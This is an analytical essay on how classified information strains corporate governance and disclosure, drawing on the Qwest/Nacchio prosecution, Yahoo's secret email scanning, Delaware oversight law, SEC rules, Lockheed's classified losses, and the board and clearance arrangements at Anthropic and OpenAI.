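Szeliga's work included estimating what Qwest would earn. In September 2000, Nacchio publicly forecast revenue of $21.3 billion to $21.7 billion for 2001. Two of Szeliga's analysts warned that revenue could be as low as $20.4 billion, and she later passed the warning on to Nacchio, according to McConnell's (2008) appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio*. Qwest depended heavily on long-term leases of network capacity, each of which brought in a single large payment. To meet the forecast, it had to sign up many more customers who would pay every month.

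In April 2001, executives told Nacchio that the market for these leases was drying up and that recurring revenue was 19% below plan. He reaffirmed the public forecast on April 24. Between April 26 and May 15 he sold 1,255,000 Qwest shares at $37 to $42 each. In September he cut the forecast by $1 billion, and by September 21 the shares had lost 60% of their January value.

Nacchio later said he had been optimistic because he expected large secret contracts. If so, Szeliga's staff could not have put those contracts in their estimates. Given the information they had, they were right to warn him, and he may have had a reason to discount the warning. But an uncleared colleague could not have told whether he knew something important or was ignoring bad news.

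### The Classified Information Procedures Act

Prosecutors charged Nacchio with 42 counts of insider trading. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of the 19 counts covering his sales in April and May 2001 and acquitted him of the counts covering January to March. The judge, Edward Nottingham, sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit $52 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Qwest Chief Executive Officer Joseph Nacchio Sentenced to 72 Months* (2007).

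Nacchio wanted to use classified evidence to show that he had good reason to expect more revenue. He said Qwest was in line for an NSA project called Groundbreaker, a $2 billion private network for the government called GovNet, and a network between the United States and South America. He also wanted to show that the NSA had withheld work from Qwest because he refused to join a surveillance program.

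The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs classified evidence in criminal trials. Congress wanted to prevent graymail, in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court so that the government will drop the case. The act gives judges a way to tell graymail from cases where the secrets matter to the defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2012).

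A defendant must first notify the court and the prosecutors of the classified information he expects to reveal. The judge then holds a hearing, in private if the government asks, and decides what is relevant and admissible. If the judge allows some of the information, the government can offer a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or an admission of the facts the information would prove. The judge accepts the substitute only if the defendant can make his case substantially as well with it as with the original information. If he can't and the government still refuses to release the information, the judge can dismiss some or all of the charges. The government can appeal these rulings before the trial ends.

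The act therefore penalizes the government for withholding evidence that a defendant needs, but it does nothing for a defendant whose evidence the judge considers irrelevant. *What Nacchio Tells Us about the NSA*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, says that Nottingham found Nacchio's first notice too vague, so Nacchio filed a more detailed one. Nottingham then allowed some of the evidence and excluded the rest. A defense filing quoted in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) says the jury could hear about a meeting with the NSA on February 27, 2001. Nacchio could testify that he and James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business, had gone there to discuss Groundbreaker and had left optimistic about revenue. But he could not tell the jury what else happened at the meeting or argue that the NSA had retaliated.

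Nottingham also ruled that Nacchio would have to testify to raise the classified defense. He did not testify, and he called no other witnesses to support the defense. Testifying would have let prosecutors question him about every warning he had received. The jury therefore never heard even the part of the defense that the judge had allowed.

### Why the appeals court rejected the defense

In March 2008, a three-judge appeals panel ordered a new trial because Nottingham had wrongly excluded an expert witness, the economist Daniel Fischel. But the panel agreed with Nottingham about the classified evidence. McConnell wrote that it could not exonerate Nacchio even if it proved everything Nacchio said it would.

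An executive with important information that investors lack must disclose it or stop trading, and if it is confidential he has to stop. Nacchio argued that secret good news offset the secret bad news, but according to the opinion, an executive who trades on the net effect of two such pieces of information "has violated the law in two respects, not none."

The full appeals court reinstated the conviction in February 2009. It held that Nottingham had properly excluded Fischel because the defense had not tried to show that his methods were reliable, according to FindLaw's *US v. Nacchio* (2009). The court vacated only part of the panel's opinion, and the rehearing was about the expert, so the ruling on classified evidence seems to have survived. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed by Nacchio's lawyers (Mahoney, Ballenger and Seltzer, 2009), did not include the classified evidence among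 its questions for the Supreme Court. The Court declined to hear the case.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, Nacchio would have lost this argument even if every document had been disclosed, which makes it hard to blame secrecy for his conviction, as his supporters have.

The ruling is awkward for any cleared executive who owns shares. If he learns in a classified meeting that his company will probably win a huge contract, he can't announce it, so he may have to stop trading until the contract becomes public, which could take years. Nacchio's options were due to expire in June 2003, so a long wait could have cost him a lot of money. Executives can usually avoid this problem by adopting a written plan for future sales while they have no important inside information. But an executive who regularly meets intelligence agencies may rarely be without such information, and he can't fully explain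 the difficulty to an uncleared lawyer.

### The civil case

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also sued Nacchio and other Qwest executives for fraud, alleging that they had disguised one-time sales of network capacity as recurring revenue. Some of the buyers were intelligence agencies, and the executives wanted to use those contracts to show that government demand was steady.

The Classified Information Procedures Act does not apply to civil cases. The government instead invoked the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule that lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could harm national security. The court then treats the evidence as unavailable and may dismiss a claim if losing that evidence deprives the defendant of a valid defense.

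Magistrate Judge Craig Shaffer was concerned that the executives might not be able to defend themselves fully. McConville (2008) reported in *SEC Could Shelve Nacchio Case* that Shaffer recommended dropping the charges. The SEC instead rewrote its complaint to cover only specific sales that involved no secrets. In March 2009, Judge Krieger refused to dismiss the narrower claims in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Nacchio et al* (Krieger, 2009). The judge reasoned that secret sales to intelligence agencies had no apparent bearing on whether Qwest had properly accounted for its sales to other customers.

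That outcome seems fair to the executives, but it meant the SEC could no longer challenge Qwest's accounting for such sales in general. A company with many classified customers could therefore be harder to sue over how it reports revenue.

### Whether the NSA punished Qwest

Nacchio claimed that NSA officials at the February meeting asked Qwest to join a second program, that he refused because he thought it illegal, and that the agency then denied Qwest work. The government redacted the description of the program. In July 2001, the NSA awarded Groundbreaker to a group of companies called the Eagle Alliance.

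There is fairly good evidence that the NSA asked for something. In a July 2006 interview quoted in emptywheel's *Groundbreaker and the Secret Request*, Payne said the agency was disappointed by Qwest's decision and raised the matter again in meeting after meeting. He said Nacchio had told the agency that Qwest could not do something its general counsel had advised against, but might agree if they found a legal way. emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) quotes an unnamed official who told the New York Times that the NSA had meant to single out only foreigners and that Nacchio had misunderstood the proposal. The official thus disputed Nacchio's account of the program but conceded that there was a proposal.

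The evidence of retaliation is weaker. The best of it comes from a defense filing quoted in emptywheel's *The Prosecutors' Response to Nacchio*. According to the filing, a government memo summarizing interviews with the agency's lawyers stated that Qwest lost work as a direct result of Nacchio's refusal. The government disavowed the statement after the defense pointed it out to the court.

Prosecutors replied that Qwest was one of more than a dozen vendors to the Eagle Alliance. Qwest's role as a vendor doesn't rule out retaliation, since a share of the work is worth less than the whole contract, but an agency determined to punish Qwest could presumably have kept it out altogether. The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version of events "a lie" and said his team had been ready to discredit it.

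The accounts also differ on dates. In 2006 Nacchio's lawyer said the government had asked for customers' phone records in fall 2001, after the stock sales. The filings unsealed in 2007 put the NSA's request in February 2001. These may have been two separate requests. Another of his lawyers declined to say whether they concerned the same program, according to Nakashima and Eggen's *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11*.

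Even if the claim is true, it does not help Nacchio much. If he disappointed the NSA in February, he had some reason to worry about Groundbreaker by the time he sold his shares in April. The claim still matters because an agency that can secretly punish a company for refusing an illegal request has great power over it. The courts found the issue irrelevant to the stock sales, so no jury ever weighed the evidence.

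### What Qwest's lawyers and directors could have known

Drake Tempest, Qwest's general counsel, probably knew more than the finance staff. Payne's account implies that Tempest knew enough about the NSA's request to advise against it. Tempest also had to approve officers' plans for automatic stock sales, after determining that the officers had no important inside information. He approved two such plans for Nacchio, in February and May 2001.

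It is unclear whether Tempest knew about the contracts Nacchio expected. If he did not, he was certifying something he could not check. If he did, and thought them as valuable as Nacchio later claimed, he should have refused to approve the plans. Qwest's check on insider trading depended on its lawyer knowing what its executives knew, so secrecy could make it fail even if everyone acted in good faith.

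The directors could have learned about Groundbreaker, which was not classified, and asked how likely Qwest was to win it. They could have examined the classified work only if they were cleared for it, and it is unclear whether any director other than Nacchio, the chairman, was. Even without clearances, they could have asked the finance staff for a forecast that excluded any revenue the staff could not verify. Nacchio would then have had to persuade them to rely on contracts he could not describe, and they would at least have known they were taking his word for it.

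### Yahoo's secret email program

On October 4, 2016, Reuters reported that in 2015 Yahoo had secretly searched all its customers' incoming email for the NSA or the FBI. The report, which Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016) reproduces, said that a classified directive sent to Yahoo's legal team required the company to look for a particular set of characters in messages to hundreds of millions of accounts. Reuters did not learn what the characters were or whether Yahoo had handed anything over.

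Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose in court. Yahoo had fought an earlier demand in 2007 and lost. Some experts on surveillance law thought Yahoo could have objected to the breadth of the new demand or to having to write a special program. Others pointed out that courts had allowed the government to search phone carriers' traffic for specific content, and saw no reason to treat email differently.

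Mayer could at least weigh these arguments, whereas Vodafone's cleared staff may be forbidden to tell a manager that a demand exists. By Payne's account, Nacchio had the same chance and turned the NSA down. An informed chief executive can refuse, negotiate or go to court, but she may also give in, and employees who disagree may not find out until afterwards.

Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, asked Yahoo's email engineers to write a program that picked out the matching messages and stored them for remote retrieval. They did not involve the security team, which found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in.

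The mistake was reasonable, because a foreign spy who had broken into Yahoo might have installed something very similar. But investigating the company's own program left the team less time to look for real intruders. Yahoo announced in September 2016 that state-sponsored hackers had gained access to 500 million accounts in 2014.

The team could also have deleted the program, as it would a hacker's, and Yahoo might then have stopped complying with a legal demand that the team had never heard of. There is no report that this happened, but executives who hide a program from the security team must either take that risk or explain the program once the team finds it. Yahoo's team found the program after only a few weeks, and more people then knew about it.

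Alex Stamos, Yahoo's chief information security officer, resigned when he learned that Mayer had authorized the program. According to Reuters' sources, he told his staff that the company had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. His team, which had not been told about the program, might have caught the flaw if it had reviewed the program first.

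It is unclear whether the directive prevented Mayer and Bell from telling Stamos. They had to tell the email engineers enough to write the program, so the secrecy rules evidently allowed some technical staff to know. A security reviewer would have needed to know about as much as the engineers, and perhaps nothing about the government's target.

### Yahoo's reply and the order itself

Reuters first relied on two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. An updated version, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Yahoo 'secretly scanned customer emails for US intelligence'*, cites three former employees and a fourth person. Stamos declined to be interviewed, and his June 2015 announcement that he had joined Facebook mentioned no dispute, so the account of his reasons for leaving comes from others.

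Yahoo at first said only that it was "a law abiding company". It then called the article misleading and said that it interpreted every government request narrowly. It added that the scanning described in the article "does not exist on our systems", according to IAPP's *Yahoo allegedly scanned emails for US intel but questions remain*. Yahoo used the present tense, so it did not deny that the program existed in 2015.

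The New York Times reported the next day that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, had issued an order to Yahoo. According to the newspaper's sources, Yahoo had adapted its existing email filter for spam and child pornography to look for a digital signature linked to a state-sponsored terrorist organization. The scanning had since stopped. If this account is right, the order had a narrower purpose than the first report suggested, and Yahoo did not build a new program. That would make Mayer's decision to comply easier to defend, but not her decision to leave out the security team, because a change to an existing filter can also contain a dangerous flaw.

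An AI company's security team also looks for unexplained programs, such as one that copies users' conversations to an unfamiliar place. If the chief executive secretly installed one for an intelligence agency, the team might waste days treating it as an attack. Telling the team without explanation to ignore the program could be worse, because a real intruder could benefit from the same instruction.

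## Directors' duties when the facts are classified

Stockholders who lose money because a company ignored a danger can sue its directors for failing to watch for it. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law would govern such a suit. Its oversight duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks and respond to warning signs. At Qwest and Yahoo, the chief executives at least knew the secrets. Who is responsible is harder to say when a cleared employee knew of a danger but the chief executive and the board did not.

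### How the oversight duty developed

The modern duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over charges that included paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. Directors can be liable if they make no such effort or knowingly ignore the information it provides, but not just because they missed something.

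For years, few stockholders got far with this argument. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The court said a stockholder has a valid claim if the board made "no efforts to make sure it is informed" of a compliance issue critical to the business (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2019). The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue (Lockwood, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, 2019). Oversight claims remain, in a judge's words, "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

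The Blue Bell stockholder obtained the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. Directors who discuss a classified threat could have the same problem, because their minutes may not record the discussion. They could protect themselves by recording in unclassified words that a security briefing took place, who attended and whether the board acted on it, if the existence of the briefing is not secret.

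Courts also haven't settled whether the duty covers a danger that doesn't involve the company breaking the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to break into government agencies. The judge criticized the board's reporting on cybersecurity but found no bad faith, and noted that successful oversight claims had usually concerned violations of law. A supplier compromised by foreign spies is a similar risk, so directors who had never heard the warning would probably win if sued.

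### A warning the security chief may not give

In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day. The case, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, concerned David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, whom stockholders accused of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and committing some himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must watch for warning signs within their own areas. This includes reporting upward credible information that the company may be breaking the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers*.

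Laster cited an earlier decision, from 2005, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed against officers of Tower Air, an airline, who allegedly did nothing after the director of safety told them about maintenance problems. But the court was "less sure" that the officers could be liable for failing to tell the board.

The McDonald's suit failed. The court dismissed the claims against the directors that March, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reported. It later dismissed the claim against Fairhurst because the stockholders had not first asked the board to sue him, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*. But Laster's ruling on officers' duties still matters to anyone who runs security at a Delaware company.

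A security chief who is an officer would ordinarily have to tell her superiors that foreign spies may have compromised a supplier. If she learned this in a classified briefing, telling them could be a crime. Laster's opinion quotes a general rule that an agent must give the people she works for the facts they would want, if she can do so "without violating a superior duty owed by the agent to another person". Her duty to the United States, which rests on criminal law and a signed agreement, looks like a superior duty, so the rule probably excuses her from telling them.

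She has a second defense, because an officer breaches the oversight duty only by acting in bad faith, and obeying the law on classified information is hardly bad faith. Delaware courts also treat an officer who deliberately breaks the law as disloyal, even if she does it to benefit the company. She would therefore be safer under corporate law keeping the secret than revealing it.

All this is inference, because *Caremark*, *Marchand* and the McDonald's case did not involve classified information, and Laster had no reason to consider what a cleared officer should do. A court may have addressed that question in a less prominent case, but the leading decisions do not answer it.

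Even if the defense works, it covers only what she is forbidden to say. If the briefing's existence is not secret, she can tell the board she was briefed. If she let the contract renew without even recommending that the company drop the supplier, a court might decide that she ignored a warning sign and was using secrecy as an excuse.

Secrecy is more troubling where the company may be breaking the law. The telegraph companies that took part in SHAMROCK handed over customers' messages against their lawyers' advice. The oversight duty is meant to bring such a program to the board's attention. But if the program were classified, the superior-duty exception would probably excuse an officer who discovered it today from telling uncleared directors, who then could not stop it. She could still go to an inspector general or Congress, but they answer to the public, not to the company's stockholders.

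A stockholder might also be unable to prove a case about a classified warning. The federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did in the SEC's suit against Qwest's executives. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors said the Navy had failed to share secret knowledge of stealth technology that they needed to build an aircraft. The Supreme Court decided that the dispute could not be resolved without exposing secrets, so it left both sides where they stood when the suit began. If a Delaware court took the same approach, the stockholders would bear the loss from a bad decision and could hold nobody accountable for it, because the officer would have an excuse and the directors would not have known.

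### Relying on people who know more

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on information, opinions and reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. The statute does not require these people to explain everything they know. If the security chief recommends dropping the supplier but doesn't give her reasons, and the board agrees, the directors are probably protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

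Directors are less clearly protected if they reject a cleared security officer's unexplained advice to drop a supplier than if they follow it. They could rely on the finance staff's estimate of the cost of switching suppliers, but they would have no comparable report on the danger. A court would probably still defer to an honest decision to keep the supplier. But a cautious director has a reason to follow an unexplained warning, which gives cleared staff a good deal of influence over a board that cannot check their judgment.

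Directors lose this protection if they accept the security chief's word despite having reason to doubt her, for example because her earlier warnings proved baseless. The section covers directors and members of board committees, so a chief executive may not be able to use it for decisions he makes as an officer. It also does not fit a warning that comes directly from an intelligence agency, because the company did not select the agency as its expert. The board would do better to ask its own security chief to assess such a warning and make a recommendation.

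A board can also create a committee of cleared directors. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, has long had a Classified Business and Security Committee, whose members must hold suitable clearances. Such a committee can question the security staff properly, and the other directors can then rely on its conclusions under section 141(e). But an agency can still withhold a particular secret from the committee. Delaware law also normally expects directors to share important information with one another, and cleared directors could not share classified information with uncleared ones.

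Cleared directors also take on a risk that their uncleared colleagues avoid. If they hear a serious warning and do nothing, a stockholder could accuse them of knowingly ignoring it. To defend themselves, they might need to show a court what they heard and why it did not persuade them, and the government might not allow that. A director should probably ask about this before volunteering for the committee.

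Finally, a board could formally delegate the decision. It might authorize the security chief to drop any supplier without explanation if switching costs less than $50 million. This would solve the immediate problem, but the board cannot delegate everything. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), the court repeated in its Blue Bell opinion that a board may fail in its duty if it leaves compliance entirely to management.

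A board that delegates the decision to the security chief should record why, set a spending limit and require regular reports, which can be unclassified, on how often the chief used the power and what it cost. A court would probably regard such a resolution as evidence of good faith, although this is inference. A cleared committee gives the board better supervision than delegation does, but it depends on the government's cooperation. The board can delegate first because it needs nobody's permission to do so.

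### What a listed company must tell investors

SEC Rule 0-6 bars a company from including classified information in its filings. If the company omits required information for this reason, it must instead file a statement from the relevant agency. It still may not mislead investors, so if it cannot describe a classified problem, it must avoid reassuring statements that the problem makes untrue.

The Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3), which Congress added in 1977, exempts a company from these duties for actions it takes in cooperation with an agency on a national security matter, if the head of the agency ordered those actions in writing under presidential authority. Each order must describe the specific facts it covers and expires after a year unless the agency head renews it.

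The national security exemption in section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act covers only bookkeeping and accounting controls, and it requires a written order from the head of a federal agency. A company with such an order can still be liable for fraud if it deceives investors, and its directors keep their duties under Delaware law. A security chief can't claim the exemption on her own authority, and an agency official's assurance is not enough without the written order.

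The public knows little about how the government uses this power. President George W. Bush delegated it to John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, in May 2006, the same month USA Today reported that phone companies had given the NSA their customers' calling records. The timing doesn't prove a connection, though some people suspected one. Agencies must send an annual summary of their orders to the congressional intelligence committees, not to the SEC or stockholders, so investors can't tell whether a company has received one.

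Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting major events, has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

The Attorney General can postpone disclosure by telling the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement can last up to 30 days, a second can add up to 30 more, and in extraordinary circumstances a third can add up to 60 on national security grounds. After those 120 days, the SEC would have to grant any further delay. The disclosure itself must pose the risk, so a company does not qualify just because foreign spies hacked it.

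At least two companies have used the delay. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12. F5, which makes networking equipment, discovered in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had stolen some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The department approved a delay that September, and F5 disclosed the theft on October 15. An AI company whose model weights were stolen might request a similar delay, especially if an announcement would alert the thieves or encourage others to look for the same weakness.

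In both cases the company had discovered the incident itself. Suppose instead that an intelligence agency tells an AI company's security chief, in a classified briefing, that a foreign state has the company's model weights. The lawyers and finance executives who usually decide what the company must disclose may not be cleared, and they cannot judge whether an incident is material if they have never heard of it. It is unclear whether the company has "discovered" the incident when only the security chief knows about it.

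The Attorney General's power would not solve this problem, because it lets a company keep a secret from investors but does not let an employee share one with her colleagues. The company would need the agency to release an unclassified version or to clear someone who can make the decision. The company's own investigators might also find unclassified traces of the theft if the security chief could tell them where to look without revealing the secret. Meanwhile, she could not safely trade the company's shares, for the same reason that Nacchio could not.

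### Lockheed Martin's classified losses

Defense contractors have long had to tell investors about programs they cannot describe. In October 2024, Lockheed Martin reported an $80 million loss on a classified program in its aeronautics division and blamed unanticipated costs. In January 2025, it reported that classified programs had lost $1.7 billion before tax in the last quarter of 2024 and $2.0 billion for the full year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit*. Most of those losses came from a different program, in the missile division. Lockheed's shares fell 9.2% on the day of the January announcement.

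The aeronautics program then got much worse. On July 22, 2025, Lockheed reported $1.6 billion in second-quarter losses, including $950 million from that program. Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025) reported that the shares fell almost 11%, their steepest one-day drop since October 2021.

Investors therefore learned how much the program had lost, which division ran it and, in general terms, that it had run into problems with design, integration and testing. Lockheed also disclosed in its filings that the contract was fixed-price, which explains why it had to absorb so much of the extra cost. Investors did not learn what Lockheed was building, for whom, how many it had promised or which part was not working. Without those facts, an outside analyst could not easily judge whether more losses were coming.

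A proposed class action filed in July 2025 accused Lockheed of overstating its ability to review its programs' requirements and deliver what it had promised. The suit names three current and former officers and covers statements made between January 23, 2024, and July 21, 2025, according to *Khan v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025), a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, the law firm leading the case. Another stockholder sued Lockheed's leaders on the company's behalf, alleging insider trading and misleading proxy statements.

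The class action avoids much of the secrecy problem because it challenges Lockheed's public statements about its procedures. A court may be able to decide whether those statements were misleading without learning what the aircraft does. But Lockheed may want to show that it reviewed the program carefully, and the best evidence of that is probably classified. The plaintiffs may also need classified records to prove that executives knew about the problems earlier than they admitted. The case was still pending in November 2025.

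A stockholder arguing that Lockheed's board failed to supervise the program would not rely directly on *Caremark* or *Marchand*, because Lockheed is incorporated in Maryland, as the cover of its *Form 8-K* (2026) shows. What the board's classified committee knew about the program, and when, is not public. The losses do show that a company with such a committee can still make large mistakes.

Uncleared directors can still learn a lot about a classified program from its finances. They can ask how far it is over budget, how late it is and how much more it could lose, and some of the answers will eventually appear in the accounts. An AI company's directors could ask the same questions about a classified contract. But a foreign spy inside a data center may cost the company nothing until long after the damage is done, so the directors would not find a warning about the supplier in the accounts.

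### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and on November 20 it announced the closing of its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It now has public stockholders who can sue, and it must follow the disclosure rules described above.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law protects directors who strike this balance if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve.

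The requirement that directors be "informed" could cause trouble if the most important fact is classified. Delaware courts generally ask whether directors considered the important information reasonably available to them. A secret that the government refuses to share is not reasonably available, so uncleared directors who asked sensible questions could probably count as informed even if they never learned the secret. This is an inference about how a court would apply the standard. Investors who own at least $2 million of Anthropic shares, which was about 24,100 shares at the offering price, can sue over the balance.

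Anthropic's unusual structure raises a further question about who would be told the secret. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

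Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the Trust to provide accountability that its corporate form did not. But clearance rules could work against this. The Pentagon would usually require the chief executive and the chair of the board to hold clearances. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, both founders, hold those positions at Anthropic. If the company cleared only the directors it had to, these two founders could hear secrets that the directors chosen by the Trust could not.

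Anthropic could avoid this by asking the government to clear some of the Trust's directors and putting them on a committee. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the Trust's choices in October 2026, with a fourth seat vacant. Liddell was once a White House deputy chief of staff, so he has experience with government secrets. The Trust could also consider whether a candidate is likely to qualify for a clearance, although that would narrow its choice.

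The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are further removed from classified information than the directors they elect. Some have experience in national security, but that does not entitle them to see classified information held by Anthropic. Since they can replace a majority of the board, the government might treat the Trust like a parent company and require either clearances for the trustees or a resolution excluding them from access. Excluded trustees could still ask whether the directors have a procedure for classified warnings and whether any independent director takes part in it. They could not tell whether the board had responded well to a particular warning, so they might reappoint directors who had handled it badly.

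### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to delay or stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these arrangements before they allowed the restructuring. On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider the mission and not stockholders' financial interests.

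If the Foundation were excluded from classified information, as the contractor rules allow for a parent company, its committee could not see classified evidence that a model was dangerous, even though it has the power to stop such a model. The Foundation would also struggle to affirm that it has no power to harm classified contracts, since its committee could halt a model that a government customer was waiting for. Clearing the committee's members would make more sense, at least for secrets that bear on a release.

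Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when the restructuring took effect. He sat on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, although the agreement with Delaware gave him the right to attend the Group board's meetings and receive the same information as its directors. A state agreement cannot override federal classification, so this right would not extend to classified information.

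The committee had one member with extensive intelligence experience, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA until 2024. If he alone were allowed to hear a classified warning about a model, he could urge the others to block its release. They might well trust him, but they would be using the committee's most important power without knowing why. If he advised them to allow the release, they might never learn that there had been a warning.

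## Frontier AI companies: government threat warnings and a classified release threshold

AI companies have recruited many people from US intelligence and law enforcement, including Paul Nakasone, the retired general on OpenAI's board. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks employment. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people that year for counterintelligence work, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. The figures do not show how many of these people hold a clearance, so they are stronger evidence that the companies are worried about espionage than that they can receive classified information.

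### Former officials and current access

Aristedes Mahairas, who became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

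These people know how the agencies work, but officials normally lose access to classified information when they leave the job that required it. The executive order on classified information lets an agency waive need-to-know for former senior presidential appointees, but only for items they originated, reviewed, signed or received in office. Cohen could perhaps reread a paper from his time at the CIA, but he would need a new need-to-know determination to hear a current warning about a data center supplier.

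A former official can still help uncleared leaders. He may know which agency to call, and he can often guess what prompted a vague warning. But the board may mistake his guess for inside knowledge. If an agency has briefed him, he may not be allowed to say so, and the directors then cannot tell whether his opinion is informed or a guess.

There is also some evidence of current access. In February 2026, OpenAI said of its agreement with the Pentagon that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has also advertised for a senior global security investigator who must hold a US government clearance, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business news article. The job pays a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000 and includes reviewing the company's hardware, software and vendors for supply chain risks. The person hired could easily end up in the same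 position as the security chief with the doubtful supplier.

About six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, helping it use the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). They presumably hold clearances. It is unclear whether they take part in live operations or only set up and customize the model.

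Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, is the only leader of a major AI developer whose clearance is well documented. It is unclear whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds one. A classified contract with either company would not show that its leader is cleared, because another executive might be the senior management official.

### Section 4(c) of the June memorandum

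On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The dangers it lists include malicious distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

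The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, jointly attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, helping to vet staff and improving data center security. The agencies may also give AI companies the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive.

Section 4(c) could fill a gap in the contractor rules by letting an agency use a partnership to warn an AI company about spies who want only its model weights. A company with classified contracts could also join a partnership, even though it cannot join the homeland security program for critical infrastructure.

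But the agencies have no duty to warn anyone. The memorandum states what the partnerships "may" include, and the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the effort as voluntary. Section 4(c) also does not specify who at a company should receive the intelligence, whether that person needs a clearance, or whether the chief executive must hear at least an unclassified version. An agency could therefore satisfy the section by briefing one cleared employee.

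Different agencies could also brief different employees. The memorandum directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable". If the NSA warned the security chief about a supplier while the Department of Energy warned the head of data centers about the same supplier, each employee might think the evidence was thin. They could discuss the warnings only if each had permission to know what the other had been told.

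Section 5(b) could create another group of employees who know things their bosses don't. It orders the government to start building a reserve of outside AI experts who can help with national security problems when needed. An engineer who joined might receive a clearance for that work and return to her company with knowledge she could not share there.

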